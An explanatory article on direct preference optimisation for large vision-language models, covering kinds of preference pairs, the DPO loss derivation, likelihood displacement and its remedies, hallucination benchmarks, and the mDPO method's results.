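# Direct preference optimisation for visual alignment: how models learn preferences that depend on images, and where those preferences transfer

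## What does it mean to train a model on preferences between images?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a machine-learning model on pairs of alternatives, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen item relative to the rejected one. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for text-only language models, and within months other groups were applying it to models that deal with images. Researchers use it to train models to describe pictures truthfully, to predict which of two pictures people will like better, and to generate pictures that people like. The phrase "preferences between images" is a poor fit for much of the work on truthful description, because nobody compares two images in it.

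### The model and its training

A large vision-language model (LVLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. For example, it can answer the question "What colour is the car?" about a photograph. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes three parts of an LVLM: a vision encoder, which turns the picture into numbers; a language model; and a network that connects the two. Developers usually train the encoder on images and the language model on text before joining them.

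Training then has three stages: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference alignment (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2024, *MIA-DPO*). In pretraining, the model learns from a large number of images paired with text until it can produce a sensible caption. In SFT, it learns to reproduce good answers to questions and instructions. The last stage, preference alignment, uses much less data. LLaVA-v1.5, an open LVLM that many experiments in this field start from, was pretrained on 558,000 image-text pairs and fine-tuned on 665,000 instruction examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, then trained it on 10,000 preference pairs, about as many as most earlier groups had used.

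A third stage, preference training, is useful because a model sees only good answers during SFT. If the answer is "The car is white", training makes that sentence more likely, but no example marks the nearly identical "The car is red" as a mistake. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, attribute hallucination, meaning statements about an image that the image does not support, to this lack of negative feedback. In their human evaluation, 45.9% of responses from OpenAI's GPT-4V, the most advanced LVLM of the time, contained obvious hallucinations. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, argue more generally that comparisons help where several answers are acceptable but some are better than others.

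The diagnosis in *RLHF-V* is plausible, but its own experiments suggest other causes as well. Captions from the web often mention things that are not in the picture. Random cropping, commonly used to vary the training images, can remove an object that the text still describes. Yu and colleagues found that further supervised training on questions with human-written answers already lowered the hallucination rate significantly, so some of the problem comes from the data used in earlier training stages. Models also tend to invent objects that are common in their training data. Li and colleagues found that about half of the objects invented by several LVLMs were among the ten most common in MSCOCO, the photograph collection from which most of the models' instruction data came.

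### Four kinds of pair

Suppose a photograph shows a white car beside a red motorcycle. Researchers can build four kinds of preference pair around such a scene, and they differ in what the model is given, what it has to do, and what "preferred" means.

| Kind of pair | The model receives | The model produces | The preference refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pair | One or more images and a question | A text | Two texts about the same image or images |
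| Input-image pair | A question and, in turn, each of two images | The same text in both cases | How well each image fits that text |
| Judged image pair | Two images, often with the prompt behind them | A verdict | The two images, as people see them |
| Output-image pair | A text prompt | An image | Two images made for that prompt |

In an **answer pair**, the question might be "What colour is the car?", with "The car is white" as the chosen answer and "The car is red" as the rejected one. The mistake is natural because something else in the picture is red. The labeller compares the two sentences, using the photograph as evidence without judging its quality.

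An **input-image pair** instead keeps the question and answer fixed and changes the picture. Wang and colleagues use the original photograph as the chosen image and a random crop of less than 20% of it as the rejected one. The crop might show little more than the motorcycle's front wheel. Training makes "The car is white" more probable with the whole photograph than with the crop. The label comes from how the researchers made the pair, so no person has to choose between the images. "Preferred" means only that one image supports the sentence better.

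A **judged image pair** is the first kind of example here that depends on which pictures people like. The model sees two images, perhaps both generated from the words "a white car beside a red motorcycle", and has to pick the one people prefer. Even if both show the right vehicles in the right colours, people may prefer one for its light or because the other has a bent wheel. A model trained to make this choice is called a judge model. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes one trained on 798,090 human choices on 433,760 pairs of images.

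An **output-image pair** trains an image generator, which takes a prompt and returns a picture. The chosen image might show the scene as described, and the rejected one a red car beside a white motorcycle. A common source is Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset in which each entry holds a text prompt, two images and a label for each image. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) uses the second version of the dataset and reports that it has roughly a million entries but only about 59,000 distinct prompts. The same entry can serve as a judged image pair, to train a model to recognise the better picture, or as an output-image pair, to train a model to generate pictures like it.

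The usual vocabulary blurs these differences. Liu and colleagues begin *MIA-DPO* by defining "visual preference alignment" as training LVLMs to predict "human preferences between visual inputs". That definition fits judged image pairs, but their own training data consists of pairs of text answers about the same set of images, one correct and one that the model produced while most of its attention was on the wrong image. In one example, close to the scene above, the question was about the colour of a car in one image, and the model answered with the colour of a motorcycle in another. Elsewhere they call the field an extension of preference alignment "with image inputs", which describes their work much better. Shukla, Jandial and Ross (2026) still use the looser term in *S2H-DPO*, where the pairs are also texts.

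The distinction matters because there is no reason to assume that results for one kind of pair carry over freely to another. A model that has learned to stop calling the white car red has not practised predicting which of two pictures of white cars people would prefer. A judge model that predicts those preferences very well may still miscount the wheels, and most experiments on image generators involve no question answering. The skills may overlap, since all these tasks depend on recognising what is in a picture, but how much they overlap has to be tested. Until then, experiments on answer pairs are evidence only about answer pairs.

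### From human labels to machine labels

The first work aimed to reduce hallucination. For *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (September 2023), Sun, Shen and colleagues showed crowdworkers two answers to the same question about an image. The workers picked the one with fewer hallucinations, or the more helpful one if neither had any. The team used 10,000 of these preferences to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, and used its scores to train an LVLM called LLaVA-RLHF by reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues instead used a variant of DPO to train their system, RLHF-V. Their annotators rewrote the wrong segments of an answer and left the rest alone, so the chosen and rejected texts differ only where the model had erred. The resulting 1,400 items had an average of 2.65 corrected segments each. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections,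 positions for 20.3%, and attributes such as colour for 10.0%.

Two other groups replaced the annotators with a stronger model. In *Beyond Hallucinations*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) present HA-DPO, in which GPT-4 compares an LVLM's description with detailed human annotations of the image and corrects any mismatches. GPT-4 then rewrites both the original and the corrected description, because otherwise every rejected text would be in the LVLM's style and every chosen one in GPT-4's, and the model could learn the style and ignore the facts. Without this step, their model lost fluency during training and eventually repeated the same word or sentence.

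*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) introduces POVID, which uses the stronger model, GPT-4V, to write bad answers instead of judging them. The team treated 17,000 existing answers as correct and had GPT-4V insert errors to make the rejected ones. The approach is cheap, but it depends heavily on the existing answers being correct. Sun and colleagues point out that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the source dataset from captions and object locations, and some of its statements do not match the images. POVID also shows that the four kinds of pair can be combined. In a further step, the researchers add noise to the image and treat the words the model then favours as rejected, so both the text and the image differ between the two sides.

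All four projects aimed mainly to reduce hallucination, which is still a central target, but the methods competing with DPO have changed. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) describes DPO as the simpler, offline option, meaning that the preference pairs exist before training begins. It also reports renewed interest in methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which sample several fresh outputs for each prompt and reward those that score above the group's average. Shukla and colleagues still used DPO in 2026, applying it to Qwen3-VL, a much newer model than LLaVA-v1.5.

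### Three families of test, and the level of chance

Researchers check the results with hallucination tests, question-answering tests, and measures of agreement with human choices.

CHAIR measures hallucination in a model's captions as either the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image or the share of captions that mention at least one such object. If a caption of the example photograph mentions a car, a motorcycle and a dog, one of the three objects is hallucinated. The score depends on how the instruction is worded. When Li and colleagues changed theirs from "Generate a short caption of the image" to a request for a "brief description", the original LLaVA's object-level score rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. They therefore devised POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a car in the image?" Sun and colleagues objected that a model's answers to such questions sometimes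 disagree with its longer descriptions, and they built MMHal-Bench, which has 96 open-ended questions graded by GPT-4. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on that test, so they used human graders instead. AMBER measures hallucination and also how many of the objects in an image a description covers, which helps identify models that avoid mistakes by saying very little.

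Question-answering tests measure broader abilities. ScienceQA and MathVista contain science and mathematics questions, while BLINK and NLVR2 include tasks that need more than one picture. In NLVR2, the model decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. The natural measure for judge models is agreement with people, which is the share of image pairs on which the model picks the same image as people did.

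To interpret these percentages, one needs to know what a model could score without looking at the picture. Guessing gives 50% with two equally common options and 25% with four. Liu and colleagues report 52.1% for LLaVA-v1.5 on NLVR2, which is barely better than guessing. One way to compare different tests is to calculate how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score a model has covered. This is (*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *s* is the score and *c* is chance, both as fractions. A score of 60% covers 20% of the distance when there are two options and about 47% when there are four.

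The floor also depends on the measure. The correct answer to half of POPE's questions is "yes", so a model that always says "yes" gets 50% of them right. But POPE's main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) with recall (the share of objects present that get a "yes"). A model that always says "yes" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 66.67%. MultiModal-GPT, an early LVLM, got exactly that score in two of POPE's three versions because it answered "yes" to every question.

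Chance accuracy also matters when interpreting gains. Zhao and colleagues report that HA-DPO raised the POPE accuracy of another early model, MiniGPT-4, from 51.13% to 86.13%. The starting score is close to the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model was barely doing the task. Some of the 35-point gain may therefore reflect learning to answer yes-or-no questions at all. Li and colleagues had measured MiniGPT-4 at between 66.6% and 77.8% on the same benchmark, though possibly in a different version or with a different set-up.

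Errors in POPE's answer key make it difficult to compare the highest-scoring models. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, relabelled the benchmark's images and found that 9.3% of the questions marked "yes" should have been "no" and that another 13.8% had no clear answer. After they corrected the errors and removed the unclear cases, InternVL2.5-26B, which had the best average F1 of the 17 models tested, dropped to tenth place. On the original labels, only 1.3 percentage points separated first place from tenth, and many models already answer more than 90% of both the "yes" and the "no" questions correctly.

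## How does direct preference optimisation turn a pair into a change in the model?

All of these test scores depend on how likely a model is to write one answer rather than another, and DPO adjusts those likelihoods directly. An LVLM writes its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in "The car is white" gives the probability of the whole answer. This product becomes tiny for longer answers, so researchers add the natural logarithms of the probabilities instead. A log-probability of −40 means about four chances in 10¹⁸, which is normal for one exact wording among the many possible.

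DPO needs four log-probabilities for each pair. Two are for the chosen and rejected answers under the model in training, and two are for the same answers under the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the formula that combines them. The same derivation applies to LVLMs, with the image added to the question as input.

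### From a choice to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. It supposes that every answer *y* to a question *q* about an image *m* has a reward *r*, a number that nobody observes but that governs what people choose. The chance that a person picks answer y⁺ over answer y⁻ is then

P(y⁺ over y⁻) = exp r(m, q, y⁺) / [exp r(m, q, y⁺) + exp r(m, q, y⁻)] = σ( r(m, q, y⁺) − r(m, q, y⁻) )

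where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to both rewards changes nothing.

Older methods, including the one behind LLaVA-RLHF, use a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. They train the main model to do two things at once, earn a high reward and stay near its starting point:

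maximise: average reward of π's answers − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π(y | m, q) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to an answer, and π₀ is the corresponding probability for the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of log(π / π₀) over answers generated by the model being trained. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The constant β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues include the penalty because a reward model is accurate only for answers similar to those in its training data, and because without a penalty the trained model may produce only a single high-scoring answer.

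This objective has an exact solution. With some rearrangement it becomes −β × KL(π ‖ π′) + β log Z, where

π′(y | m, q) = π₀(y | m, q) × exp( r(m, q, y) / β ) / Z(m, q)

Z, the partition function, is the sum of π₀ × exp(r / β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Z does not depend on π, so the best π is the one that makes the KL term zero, which is π′. This ideal model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to answer "white" and "red", and "white" has a reward 0.1 higher. The ideal model then answers "white" 2.7 times as often as "red" if β is 0.1, but only 1.2 times as often if β is 0.5.

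Nobody can compute Z in practice, because the sum runs over every possible text. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(m, q, y) = β log[ π′(y | m, q) / π₀(y | m, q) ] + β log Z(m, q)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. It needs only the two models' probabilities, so a separate reward model is unnecessary. The second term is the same for both answers in a pair, because both answer the same question about the same image. It therefore cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is the modelled probability that the chosen answer wins, and DPO trains π to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is

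L(DPO) = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | m, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m, q) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | m, q) / π₀(y⁻ | m, q) ] )

The expression inside σ is the margin, the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The loss turns a reinforcement-learning problem into two-way classification, and the model does not have to generate text during training.

The Z terms cancel only if the image stays the same. In an input-image pair the image changes, so the two values of Z differ and do not cancel. Wang and colleagues use a loss of the same form for such pairs, which may well be useful but does not follow from this derivation. Putting *m* into the formula also does not guarantee that the model will use the image or the rest of its input. Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *Context Blindness in DPO* that removing a helpful caption barely changed the margins of DPO-trained models.

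### How hard each pair pushes

Before the first training step the two models are identical. Every implicit reward is zero, and the loss on every pair is ln 2, or 0.69. Training then follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest:

∇L = −β × σ(−margin) × [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | m, q) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | m, q) ]

A training step moves against this gradient, so the term in brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the pair's weight. It starts at one half, rises towards 1 if the implicit rewards put the two answers in the wrong order, and falls towards 0 as the right order becomes clear. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises one log-probability and lowers the other without this weighting, but on a summarisation task it produced strings of the word "when".

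"Wrong" here refers to the implicit rewards, which measure change since the start of training. For example, a reference model might give the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −36, making the rejected answer about 55 times as likely. If training narrows this gap by 3, the margin at β = 0.1 is 0.3 and the pair's weight drops to 0.43. The pair now counts as correctly ranked, even though the model is still 2.7 times as likely to give the rejected answer.

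Beta also determines how far the probabilities must move to reach a given margin. A margin of 0.6 takes a relative shift of 6 in log-probability at β = 0.1, but only 1.2 at β = 0.5. A higher β keeps the model closer to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. Most LVLM studies keep the default, including those by Wang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Ko and colleagues, while *DA-DPO* (2026) uses 0.2.

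DPO often changes only part of the LVLM. *ACPO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) freezes the vision encoder and the network that connects it to the language model, and trains only the language model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) also describes DPO with a frozen vision encoder. In such a set-up, preference training can change only how the language model uses the encoder's output.

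### One loss, two outcomes

Suppose the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the chosen response, "The car is white", and −42 to the rejected response, "The car is red". Real values for such short sentences would be closer to zero, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows two possible results of training with β = 0.1.

| | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
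| Log-probability, chosen | −40 | −38 | −45 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −42 | −46 | −53 |
| Implicit reward, chosen | 0 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| Implicit reward, rejected | 0 | −0.4 | −1.1 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Modelled probability of the right ranking | 0.5 | 0.646 | 0.646 |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Outcome A is the desired one. The correct answer has become about 7 times as likely as before training (e²), and the mistake about 55 times less likely (e⁴). In outcome B the mistake has become much less likely than in A, but the correct answer has also become about 148 times less likely (e⁵). The DPO loss is the same for both because it depends only on the margin, which is 0.6 in each case. The pair also has the same weight in the next training step, so nothing in the loss favours A over B.

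Probabilities have to add up to one, so in outcome B other answers must have gained the probability that these two lost. The pair doesn't determine which ones. The probability could go to "It is a white car", which is harmless, or to "The car is blue", in which case training has replaced one hallucination with another.

### Why good answers become less likely

The gradient pushes up the probability of the chosen answer, but that probability can still fall. Both answers depend on the same network, so lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this fall "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment* and analyse it for text-only models.

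The simplest case is an answer of one token. Before producing a token, a language model represents its state as a vector, which is a list of numbers. It also has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, and the better a token's vector matches the state, the more probable that token is. DPO moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction cancels most of what they share, and the remaining direction may match a third token better than the chosen one.

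Razin and colleagues tested this by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B, an open language model, to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Variants such as lowercase "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. But when they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

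The same thing happened in a more realistic test, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to refuse unsafe requests. In more than 70% of the pairs, both the preferred and the rejected answers were refusals. After DPO, the model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Razin and colleagues found that the number of edits between the two answers in a pair did not predict how far the chosen answer's probability fell, although earlier work had suggested that a small number of edits caused the fall. A score based on the model's internal states while it processes the two answers did predict it. On groups of 512 pairs, those with high scores greatly reduced the probability of the chosen answers, while those with low scores increased it. Many pairs for LVLMs, such as those of RLHF-V, differ in only a few words, but that is not enough reason to reject a dataset, because nobody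 can tell from the wording alone which pairs will make the chosen answer less likely.

A fall in log-probability is not always harmful. *AIPO* (2024) reports a DPO variant that performed better even though the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fell. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the fall on test data as well as training data.

In the most detailed recent measurement in LVLMs, Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models on about 320,000 pairs and tracked the implicit rewards. Under plain DPO, the reward of the chosen answers rose at first and then fell back to about +2, while that of the rejected answers fell to about −25. Scores on POPE, a hallucination benchmark, also fell, from 88.48 to 86.89 for the 14-billion-parameter model and from 88.80 to 86.85 for the smaller one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the model comes to rely less on the visual evidence and more on what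 usually appears in text.

Their numbers support a milder claim. An implicit reward of +2 is still above zero, so the chosen answers were on average more likely at the end than before training. They had become less likely since their peak, as if training had begun to move from outcome A to outcome B but stopped well short. The 14-billion-parameter model also improved on some tests after DPO. Its score rose from 0.480 to 0.500 on a test of following instructions, and from 0.456 to 0.479 on reading English text in images. The pairs are proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

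### Repairs

The commonest remedy is to add a second term that rewards a high probability for the chosen answer on its own:

L = L(DPO) − γ log π(y⁺ | m, q)

The added term is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, weighted by γ, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1. In the example, the total loss starts at 0.69 + 4.0 = 4.69. It falls to 4.24 in outcome A but rises to 4.94 in outcome B, so B no longer counts as an improvement. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), which Liu and colleagues follow, tested the term on school mathematics problems. The log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during DPO without the term, but not with it. Supervised training alone was no substitute, because it made the rejected solutions more likely along with the chosen ones.

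The strength of this remedy depends on how the added term is scaled. *AIPO* divides it by the number of tokens in the answer. If the example answer had 20 tokens and γ stayed at 0.1, the total would fall from 0.89 to 0.66 in outcome B, and training would again treat that outcome as an improvement. Without the division, the added term can easily outweigh DPO's own push on the chosen answer. When β and γ are both 0.1, as in MIA-DPO, the added term's push is always stronger, because DPO's is β multiplied by a weight below 1. The gap widens during training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that γ stays fixed while DPO's weight shrinks, which increases the risk of overfitting to the chosen texts.

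A reward anchor is gentler. Wang and colleagues add

L(anchor) = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | m, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m, q) ] − δ )

which pushes the chosen answer's implicit reward above a set value δ. They set δ to 0, the level at which the answer is exactly as likely as it was before training. The sum of DPO loss and anchor starts at 1.39 in the example, falls to 1.04 in outcome A and rises to 1.41 in outcome B. Wang and colleagues write that the anchor "forces" the reward to be positive, but it is a pressure and not a hard limit. It weakens as the reward rises, so it does not keep pulling the model towards the exact wording of the training answers as the likelihood term does.

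How much the anchor helps depends on what else is in the loss. Wang and colleagues tested it with Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter LVLM, on the 96 questions of MMHal-Bench, where the top score is 6. Adding only the anchor to DPO raised the score from 2.28 to 2.36, a negligible change on such a small test. Adding it to a version that also trained on input-image pairs raised the score from 2.50 to 2.96. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that the anchor mainly reduced repetition. When they removed it from their method, the share of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's descriptions that got stuck repeating a phrase rose from 0.6% to 6.7%, while the share with hallucinations rose only from 11.6% to 13.2%.

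Huang and colleagues' own fix weakens the training pressure on the rejected answer without changing how the chosen one is treated. They multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a factor between 0 and 1, which shrinks once the margin passes a target proportional to the combined length of the two answers. With this change, the chosen reward settled near +10 and the rejected one near −20, and the larger model's POPE score rose to 89.22. They also tried DPO-Shift, an earlier and simpler method, which reached 89.00 with about half the gain in chosen reward. If the chosen reward were the main cause of hallucination, such a large difference in reward should have produced a clearer difference in scores.

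Selecting the training pairs may work better than adding a likelihood term. In the experiment on refusals, the added term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two answers were least alike on the researchers' similarity score.

### What the method takes for granted

DPO assumes a fixed set of pairs. Ideally, researchers sample two answers from the reference model and have someone choose the better one. As training goes on, the model may stop making the mistakes in the rejected answers and start making new ones that no pair covers. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes an online version that avoids this by generating new pairs from the current model and having a reward model label them. GRPO also trains on newly generated answers.

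The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that a single reward explains all the labels. This is reasonable for a question about the colour of a car. It is less reasonable when some labellers prefer short answers and others prefer detailed ones, because the trained model then learns a compromise that may suit neither group. Pairs can also contradict each other directly. Razin and colleagues show that a chosen answer loses more probability if the same text appears as the rejected answer to another prompt.

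Preference labels can also be too certain. A dataset usually records only which answer won, as if it would win every time, so a larger margin always lowers the loss a little further. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the margin under DPO reached about 27. Taken literally, that margin implies that the chosen answer would lose about twice in a trillion comparisons, and no human labelling is that reliable.

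*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* recently tested how much the labels contribute by training a 2-billion-parameter model on pairs of its own answers. The model's share of hallucinated objects fell from 8.3% to 7.3% with labels that a program had verified, to 7.9% with labels from a reward model, and to 8.2% with pairs picked at random. The paper concludes that the label adds little over random pairs. That is fair in absolute terms, but random pairs gave only a 0.1-point improvement, compared with 1 point for verified labels. The verified dataset was also about 70% larger than the random one, which may explain part of the difference.

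DPO assumes that the model could plausibly have written the answers itself, and of its assumptions, this one has the largest measured effect in LVLMs. Suppose an expert's correction has a log-probability of −200 under the reference model, and training raises it to −150. At β = 0.1, its implicit reward is now 5. Even if the rejected answer's log-probability has not changed, the pair's weight has fallen below 1%, so the pair has little further effect on training, although the model will still almost never write the correction. Yang and colleagues found this pattern in 200 answers that GPT-4V had heavily revised. Plain DPO barely changed their log-probabilities.

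They solved this by first running supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answers, then running DPO with the resulting model as the new reference. Rafailov and colleagues had already recommended something similar when the pairs come from a different model. On AMBER, 34.7% of the original LLaVA-v1.5-7B's descriptions contained hallucinations. The supervised step alone reduced this to 23.2%, the preference step alone to 22.6%, and the two together to 11.6%. The model trained with both steps also mentioned fewer of the objects in the images (47.9%, against 51.6% for the original), so some of the gain came from saying less.

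Taking both answers from the model itself avoids the mismatch, but the chosen answer can then be no better than the best that the model produces. Yang and colleagues note that both answers may contain the same hallucination, so the pair cannot correct it. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026) describes a similar limit. After DPO on self-generated pairs, Qwen2-VL-7B kept its scores on general tests, while the older and weaker LLaVA-v1.5-7B scored slightly lower on some of them. The paper attributes this partly to the poorer answers that the weaker model learned from.

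## Does the model use the image when it learns the preference?

A model can lower the DPO loss without using the image if the wording alone distinguishes the chosen answer from the rejected one. Wang and colleagues tested this in 2024 by removing the images from the training data.

### Training without the pictures

They trained two copies of Bunny-v1.0-3B on 10,000 answer pairs from Silkie, a dataset of 80,000 pairs collected from 12 LVLMs. One copy trained on the images, questions and answers, and the other on the same data without the images. On MMHal-Bench, Bunny scored 2.11 out of 6 before this training and 2.28 after ordinary DPO with images. The copy given DPO without images scored about the same or slightly higher.

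Wang and colleagues conclude that DPO can teach an "unconditional preference", a tendency to favour certain answers whatever the image shows. The experiment shows that Bunny could have made the same gain from the text alone, but not that the copy trained with images ignored them. Ordinary DPO gained only 0.17 points, which left little improvement for the images to explain, and the comparison covers one small model on one small test.

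There are good reasons to expect a model to learn the preference without using the image, though. If labellers tend to choose the longer answer, a model can lower its loss by making long answers more likely. It can also learn from style. If one of Silkie's 12 models wins most of its comparisons, Bunny can learn to write like that model. HA-DPO's rewriting step was meant to remove this cue. The third cue is plausibility. A reader can guess without the image that "The banana is yellow" probably beats "The banana is blue". "The car is white" and "The car is red" are harder to rank without the image, so the size of the problem depends on the dataset.

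A definition from *PEA-DPO* (2026) makes this more exact. It measures what an image adds to an answer as

ℓ(y) = log[ π(y | m, q) / π(y | q) ]

where π(y | q) is the answer's probability without the image. The model's preference for the chosen answer then splits into two parts:

log π(y⁺ | m, q) − log π(y⁻ | m, q) = [ log π(y⁺ | q) − log π(y⁻ | q) ] + [ ℓ(y⁺) − ℓ(y⁻) ]

The first bracket is the preference the model would have from the text alone, and the second is the image's contribution. DPO's loss depends only on their sum, so training can widen the margin by changing the first bracket alone. Separate reward models trained on answer pairs have the same weakness. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) calls these text-only shortcuts "unimodal spurious correlations".

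### Changing the picture and keeping the words

The remedy in Wang and colleagues' method, mDPO, is to train on input-image pairs as well, with this loss:

L(image) = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | m⁺, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m⁺, q) ] − β log[ π(y⁺ | m⁻, q) / π₀(y⁺ | m⁻, q) ] )

Here m⁺ is the chosen image and m⁻ is the rejected one. Both sides of the comparison contain the same sentence, so length, style and plausibility cannot distinguish them. mDPO adds this loss to the ordinary DPO loss and the reward anchor.

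As with answer pairs, the loss starts at ln 2 (0.69), and it can fall only if the model learns to treat the two images differently. Suppose the reference model gives "The car is white" a log-probability of −40 with the chosen image and −43 with the rejected one. If training makes the sentence more likely regardless of the image, both values rise equally, perhaps to −35 and −38. The two implicit rewards are then equal, so the margin is 0 and the loss stays at ln 2. If the values move to −38 and −47 instead, the margin is 0.6 at β = 0.1 and the loss falls to 0.44.

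In this example, a model that becomes completely blind has a loss of 0.85, which is above ln 2. It gives the sentence the same log-probability with either image, so it loses the advantage of 3 that the reference model gave the right image, and the margin is −0.3. On a single pair, a blind model's loss can be below ln 2 if the reference model favoured the wrong image. Its average loss cannot be below ln 2 if the reference model's average advantage for the right image is zero or more, because the loss curve bends upwards and a negative margin therefore adds more to the loss than an equally large positive margin takes away.

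A loss below ln 2 therefore proves that the model can tell the images apart, but any visible difference between them can lower the loss. The model might detect that the car is missing, or only that one picture is blurred or oddly framed. Which difference it uses depends largely on the choice of rejected image.

mDPO uses a random crop, and the paper is unclear about how much of the picture remains. It describes "randomly cropping less than 20%" of the original, which could mean keeping less than a fifth or cutting away less than a fifth. One passage says that the result "contains insufficient visual information", which suggests a small remnant. Another says that it has "parts erased", which suggests that most of the picture is left. Xing, Wang and colleagues, who later built on the method, took it to mean masking 20% of the visual input. Keeping less than a fifth makes more sense. If four-fifths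 of the photograph remained, "The car is white" would usually still be true of it, and training would penalise a correct answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried other rejected images and compared the results on Object HalBench, a captioning test that uses the CHAIR measures. With the default crop, 27.0% of Bunny's descriptions contained an invented object. The rate was 33.7% with the 20–50% crop, 32.3% with mild distortions of the whole image, and 40.7% with an unrelated image. An unrelated image is probably too easy to reject, since the model can detect the mismatch without checking details.

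### What mDPO gained and lost

| | Bunny, before | DPO | mDPO | LLaVA-v1.5-7B, before | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHal-Bench score (0–6) | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations | 58% | 56% | 42% | 57% | 65% | 54% |
| Object HalBench descriptions with invented objects | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
| AMBER descriptions with hallucinations | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 34.5% | 24.5% |
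| AMBER objects covered | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% | 51.8% | 55.1% | 52.4% |

Ordinary DPO made LLaVA hallucinate more often on MMHal-Bench and less often on Object HalBench, while Bunny hallucinated slightly less often on MMHal-Bench and slightly more often on Object HalBench. mDPO improved every hallucination measure for both models. Human experts who compared Bunny's answers on MMHal-Bench preferred the DPO version to the mDPO version in only 11% of cases.

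The input-image pairs account for only part of the improvement. Without the reward anchor, they lowered Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 44.3% to 34.3%, and adding the anchor lowered it to 27.0%. The gain on MMHal-Bench is uneven across question types. The benchmark has eight types with 12 questions each, and about half of the difference between DPO and mDPO comes from questions with a false premise, such as asking what is on the roof of a car that is not in the image. On these, Bunny scored 0.83 before training, 1.50 with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. This improvement is desirable because only the image shows that the premise is false. But on questions about attributes such as colour, the score fell from 3.92 to 3.25 with DPO and 3.08 with mDPO.

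Bunny's descriptions became more accurate but less complete. Its coverage of the objects in AMBER's images fell from 75.6% to 67.4%, a drop of about a ninth. Wang and colleagues call the decrease minor, and it is smaller than the fall in hallucinations, but a user who wants a full description would notice it. LLaVA's coverage hardly changed.

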